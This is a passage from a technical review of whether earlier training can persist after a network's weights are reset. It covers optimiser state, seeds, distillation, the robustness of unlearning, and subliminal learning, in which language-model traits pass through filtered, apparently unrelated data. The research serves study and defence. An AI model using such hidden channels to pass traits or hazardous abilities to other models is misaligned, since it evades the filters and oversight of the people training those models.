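- **Resets.** One version should keep the embeddings and another should re-draw them. Shuffled donor weights should go through the whole second phase, since that is where scale and arrangement might have different lifetimes.

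No experiment has met all of these conditions. The most useful next experiment is probably to repeat the stack task with a tuned baseline and equal compute, re-draw the embeddings, and test the models on multi-step questions after 1, 10 and 100 billion tokens.

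## Can earlier training reach a fully reset network by another route?

Earlier training can influence a network with entirely new weights if anything else that depended on the old network is kept for the second phase of training. The effect of leftover optimiser state fades within a few thousand updates at most. Training data that the old network wrote, labelled or selected can pass on much more, including whole abilities and sometimes traits that nobody can see in the data.

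### Leftover optimiser state

The Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for every weight. The first moment is an average of recent gradients and mainly determines the direction of the next step. The second moment is an average of their squares. Adam divides the first moment by the square root of the second, so the second mainly determines the step's size. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) randomly skipped updates to one or the other and found that skipping first-moment updates destabilised training far more than skipping second-moment updates.

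At each step, Adam multiplies the old average by a factor $\beta$ and adds $1-\beta$ times the new value. As Sevetlidis and Pavlidis explain, the influence of any one gradient on the average therefore halves every

$$h=\frac{\log 0.5}{\log \beta}$$

steps. This is about 7 steps for $\beta=0.9$, the usual value for the first moment, and about 693 for $\beta=0.999$, the usual value for the second. After 5,000 steps, only 0.7% of the old second moment remains.

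Suppose an engineer re-draws all the weights but forgets to clear Adam's state. At the end of the first phase, one weight's gradients were typically about 0.001 in size and varied in sign, while its gradient in the fresh network is a steady 0.01. The second moment still reflects the small old gradients, so Adam divides by too small a number. The steps are about five times their normal size after 20 updates and still about three times normal after 100. The old state soon fades, but its effect may last, because Kwok and colleagues found that tiny changes at the start of training can lead a network to a different solution.

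*Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (Takahashi, Hiwa and Hiroyasu, 2026) measured this kind of steering in small networks that kept their trained weights. The networks had to reconstruct two noisy signals from a code of only two numbers, so the signals competed for space. Two networks with different training histories reached nearly the same accuracy on each signal, and both favoured the same one. The researchers then gave both networks ten updates that favoured the other signal.

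With the old Adam state in place, one network shifted 0.195 further towards the other signal than the second network did, on a scale from −1 to 1. Clearing the state reduced this difference to 0.010. Swapping only the second moments, without changing the weights, reversed which network shifted further. The influence was strong but brief, as the two networks had similar relative accuracy again by update 500.

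The optimiser's state doesn't always matter this much. Nikishin and colleagues saw almost no difference in their agents when they cleared it, although *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) found that clearing it helped agents playing video games, and that clearing the second moment alone was quite effective. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) combined weights from two training runs and continued training with either a fresh Adam state or the state from one of the runs. The main results were the same each time, so they came from the weights. Still, clearing the state takes almost no effort, so there is little reason not to do it.

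### Other records in the training program

The running averages in batch-normalisation layers normally don't affect the weight updates, so averages left over from earlier training can only distort the first test scores after a reset. Reinforcement learning is a possible exception, because an agent that uses the old averages to choose actions will collect different data.

Old activations don't stay in a queue for long. According to Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, an entry in a queue of length $K$ lasts about $K/B$ updates with batches of size $B$. With 65,536 entries and batches of 256, the old network's activations would be gone after 256 updates.

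A slowly updated copy of the network is a more serious problem if it supplies the training targets. The copy still contains the old weights after the reset, so the reset network learns from targets computed with those weights.

### Seeds, settings and the choice of data

If an engineer re-draws the weights with the original seed, the network returns to its exact initial values. These contain nothing learned, but they can still bias the network's predictions. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave untrained language models random sequences of tokens and recorded the most likely next token. With one seed, a model with 1.2 billion parameters predicted the same token for 6.35% of long sequences, and with another seed it predicted a different token for 10.2%. The biases persisted through training, and the researchers could use them to distinguish models that differed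 only in their initial weights.

*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models differing only in initial weights or data order became harder to tell apart as training continued up to a trillion tokens. The two results may be compatible, because a test designed to find the initial bias could detect differences that a general classifier misses. Either way, a reset network may resemble its predecessor because of their shared seed alone.

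Text generation has a similar problem because models usually choose each token partly at random. In *Break Step* (2026), five models each generated many texts with one shared sampling seed. Between 6% and 9% of the texts shared their first three words with another text from the same model, compared with at most 0.3% when every request had its own seed. Models that shared a vocabulary also tended to produce the same words at the same positions. Two networks trained on such texts could therefore learn the same phrases even if their teachers had nothing else in common.

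People can also carry information between phases. Wu and colleagues improved a randomly initialised T5 model just by lowering its normalisation gains by hand, after seeing that training had lowered them. A learning rate or stopping point that an engineer chose after watching the first run can have a similar effect. Using the same settings for the baseline gives it the same benefit, unless those settings suit only one of the networks.

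The old network can also influence which data the new one sees, as it did through the replay buffers that Nikishin and colleagues kept. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a language-model version in which the old model only scores existing examples, and the researchers train the new model on those that best match the old model's trait.

### Learning from the old network's outputs

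In distillation, a network called the student learns to reproduce the outputs of another, called the teacher. It usually does this by minimising

$$D(p_T\,\|\,p_S)=\sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to answer $v$. The value is zero when they agree completely. Distillation into a student with random weights is a full reset of the weights, but the training targets in the second phase come from the first.

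*Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to keep an agent's behaviour while discarding its representations. An agent's training data change as it improves, and the researchers suspected that it keeps using features learned from early data even when better ones are possible. Their method repeatedly trains a newly initialised student network to copy the agent's choices and its predictions of future reward, then replaces the agent with the student. The student can learn from stored experience or from new experience as the agent collects it, and the two versions performed similarly.

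On games with 500 training levels, the method improved average performance on levels not used in training. In one game, Climber, performance on the training levels did not improve, which fits the idea that the student learned similar behaviour with more general features.

The researchers tested the idea more directly on CIFAR-10 images. They trained a ResNet-18, the teacher, for 1,000 epochs on altered data, such as a small set of images that gradually grew or wrong labels that were gradually corrected. After another 1,500 epochs on the full, correct data, its training accuracy was almost normal but its test accuracy was clearly lower. A fresh student network then learned the teacher's top answers for the training images, without ever seeing the true labels. The student reached the test accuracy of a network trained on unaltered data throughout.

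The student could avoid the effects of the teacher's early training because nearly all of the teacher's answers on the training images were correct, which made the student's training data almost the same as the baseline's. If the early training had also corrupted those answers, the student would have learned the errors.

Igl and colleagues also measured how useful the features from the altered phase were for the real task by training a linear classifier on them. The network's final test accuracy hardly fell when the classifier reached only about 30% accuracy, but dropped markedly when it reached about 60%. The harmful features were therefore good enough for the network to reuse, but too poor for it to generalise well.

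### Removing an ability by distillation

Unlearning methods try to remove an ability from a trained model, but they often only stop the model from displaying it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a student distilled from such a model would still inherit the hidden ability. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then tried to remove its Korean. In a second experiment, they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. To check for a hidden ability, they retrained each model briefly on the removed material and measured how quickly the ability returned.

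Their first experiment separated the effect of a model's outputs from the effect of its weights. They trained a teacher that had never seen the unwanted material, then trained two students to match its outputs almost perfectly. One student started from the weights of the model that had learned both abilities, and the other started from random weights. The first student regained the unwanted ability quickly, while the second took about as long as the teacher to learn it. The two students had behaved almost identically before the test, so the difference came from what remained in the first student's weights.

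The researchers then used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. Students with random weights regained the ability much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as models trained only on filtered data. The student's resistance to relearning depended on the quality of the teacher. One unlearning method produced a less resistant student, and its arithmetic teacher still solved 6.8% of the unwanted problems and only 62% of the wanted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best method.

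Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a partial reset:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is a fresh random draw of the weights, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to replace, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha=0$ the student starts as a copy of the unlearned model, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$ it starts from scratch. This is close to Ash and Adams's shrink-and-perturb method, but the distillation afterwards restores only the behavior that the unlearned model shows.

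The main experiments used $\beta=0.1$ and values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8. Training continued until the student regained at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted abilities or had gone through all the pretraining data once. More damage made the unwanted ability harder to recover but required more training to repair. For Korean, this trade-off was roughly linear, and even $\alpha=0.2$ made a noticeable difference. For arithmetic, the improvement became meaningful only at about $\alpha=0.55$. At the strongest setting, the resulting model was as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60–80% as much computation.

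Calling these students "noised" is slightly misleading. At $\alpha=0.8$, a student keeps 20% of each old weight and adds noise at 8% of the usual initial scale. If the old weights are about as large as fresh ones, the part that remains is 2.5 times as large as the noise. The old arrangement is therefore still there when distillation begins, and further training presumably overwrites much of it. The researchers found that shrinking the weights without any noise could work too.

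The method worked less well at removing hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google. It made the knowledge harder to recover but lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues suspect the model was not repaired enough, since the distillation data was only 0.015% of the size of the original pretraining corpus.

### Traits in apparently unrelated data

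So far, distillation seems to pass on only what the teacher's outputs show. Cloud and colleagues found an important exception in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes their basic design:

1. Researchers give a language model a trait, for instance with an instruction that it loves cats.
2. This teacher continues lists of numbers, and a filter removes anything that refers to the trait.
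3. A student, which starts as a copy of the original model without the instruction, trains on the numbers.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with a 7-billion-parameter model. The original model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers. A student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference for cats chose them in 2.9%, and a student of the teacher with that preference chose them in 91.1%.

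Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that suggests why a shared starting point matters. For squared error, the idea is short. Let teacher and student start from the same weights, and let the teacher's training change its weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ describe how the outputs on the unrelated inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, and one gradient step to reduce the difference changes the student's weights by

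$$\Delta_S=\eta J^\top J\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T^\top\Delta_S=\eta\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, and it points at least partly in the same direction unless the teacher's training left the unrelated outputs unchanged. If the teacher's change was a gradient step on some task, the student's step also improves performance on that task, or at least doesn't worsen it, whatever the unrelated inputs were. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the guarantee no longer holds, because most of the gap between their outputs comes from their random initializations.

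The effect is easier to study in a small digit classifier that has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify MNIST digits. The extra outputs aren't trained directly, but they change because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student then learns to match only those extra outputs, on images of pure noise. In Li and colleagues' version, a student with the teacher's initial weights classified 75.2% of real digits correctly without ever training on one. A student with different initial weights reached 9.5%, no better than guessing.

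The theorem covers one small step, but real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the explanation still holds. Over 100 seeds, students with only three extra outputs averaged 55.3% accuracy on digits. The gradient for matching the teacher and the gradient for classifying digits were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly the same way on 78% of steps. Almost all of the students' ability to classify digits depended on this small overlap. Removing the shared component at every step cut their accuracy to 10.1%, though they matched the extra outputs just as well.

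### The same initial weights or new ones?

Returning a network to its saved initial weights can remove less of the earlier training's influence than drawing new ones if the old network produced the second-phase data. The reset network then starts from the same weights as its teacher did, as in the theorem. If the data don't depend on the old network, the saved weights carry over nothing it learned, though their particular random values can still make the two networks similar.

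Li and colleagues go too far in calling shared initialisation a strict prerequisite for the effect, although new random weights did eliminate transfer in their digit classifier. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) re-randomised parts of the student separately. New hidden layers weakened transfer, but it returned when there were enough extra outputs. Re-randomising the weights to the extra outputs strongly suppressed transfer, and re-randomising the weights to the digit outputs reduced accuracy to chance.

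The last result occurs because the student never trains its digit outputs, so new random ones cannot decode whatever its hidden layers have learned. Low accuracy after a new draw therefore doesn't always show that earlier training failed to reach the student. A linear probe might still detect its influence in the hidden layers.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested language models that differed in their initial weights or pretraining data in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained students on a teacher's number lists and counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The last column gives the median increase in the animal's probability among the counted students.

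| Model family | What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Initial weights, but not pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 |
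| OLMo | Pretraining text, but not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Different initial weights greatly reduced the effect in Pythia but did not eliminate it. In OLMo, sharing initial weights but not text had no visible advantage over sharing neither. The strongest effects between different Pythia models often required so much training on numbers that the students became worse at ordinary language, so these results may overstate what would happen in practice.

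Some of the transfer depends little on initial weights. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that kept only how often the teacher used each number. These lists preserved 40–92% of the same-model effect in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. If the trait changes visible statistics of the data, a student with new weights may also learn the trait from them.

All of these students were already pretrained, so the experiments don't show what happens right after a full reset. A network may acquire little from a teacher early in its training. In a version where students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, students with only 2,000 pretraining steps acquired almost nothing from well-trained teachers, but students with 4,000 steps could acquire the preference. A reset network that keeps training on the old network's data could therefore pick up a trait later.

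A teacher can pass on a trait without writing the training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trains only on its own outputs, and the scores it gets from a judge model with a hidden trait can be enough to pass on that trait. Training each new model to learn from its predecessor doesn't reliably remove the trait either. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studied chains of models trained this way and found that a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly.

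Subliminal learning might also limit partial resets like those of Lee and colleagues. A shrunken copy of the teacher shares much of its weight structure, so training the copy to match the teacher's outputs could restore some of what the shrinking weakened. Lee and colleagues' results show that more damage helps, but don't separate what was restored this way from what remained in the weights.

### A protocol for a clean reset

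Before claiming that a reset removed a network's history, an experimenter should close every route in this table.

| Possible route | What to do before the second phase | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, biases and normalisation gains | Draw them from the original initial distribution with a new seed, and return fixed starting values to their defaults | Compare them with the first phase's initial and final values |
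| Optimiser | Clear both moments and the step counter, and restart the learning-rate schedule | Save the state before the first update |
| Running statistics, queues and averaged copies | Reset or empty them | List every saved object that the training program loads |
| Random seeds | Use new seeds for data order and text generation, and repeat the experiment with several | Record the seeds and the order of the examples |
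| Training data | Exclude anything the old network wrote, labelled, scored, selected or collected, including replay buffers | Record where each dataset came from |
| Tokenizer | Choose it independently of the first phase, and use the same one for the baseline | Compare the vocabularies |
| Settings | Choose them without using the first run, or tune both networks equally | Record every trial, including failed ones |
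| Baseline | Match the architecture, data and amount of training | Compare several seeds, and set in advance how small a difference counts as none |

The checks matter because a reset can fail without anyone noticing. Tang and colleagues had to train new models for their comparison after finding that some published Pythia models, which were supposed to have different initial weights, had not used different initialisation seeds.

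Sometimes the second phase has to use data generated by the old network, as in distillation. The experimenter can then claim only that the weights were reset, and needs a control to test whether earlier training influences the new network through the data. The control is a second teacher with the same architecture and initial weights, trained without the part of the first phase being tested, that generates data in the same way. If fresh students of the two teachers differ more than students of the same teacher do, that part of the first phase has influenced the students through the data.
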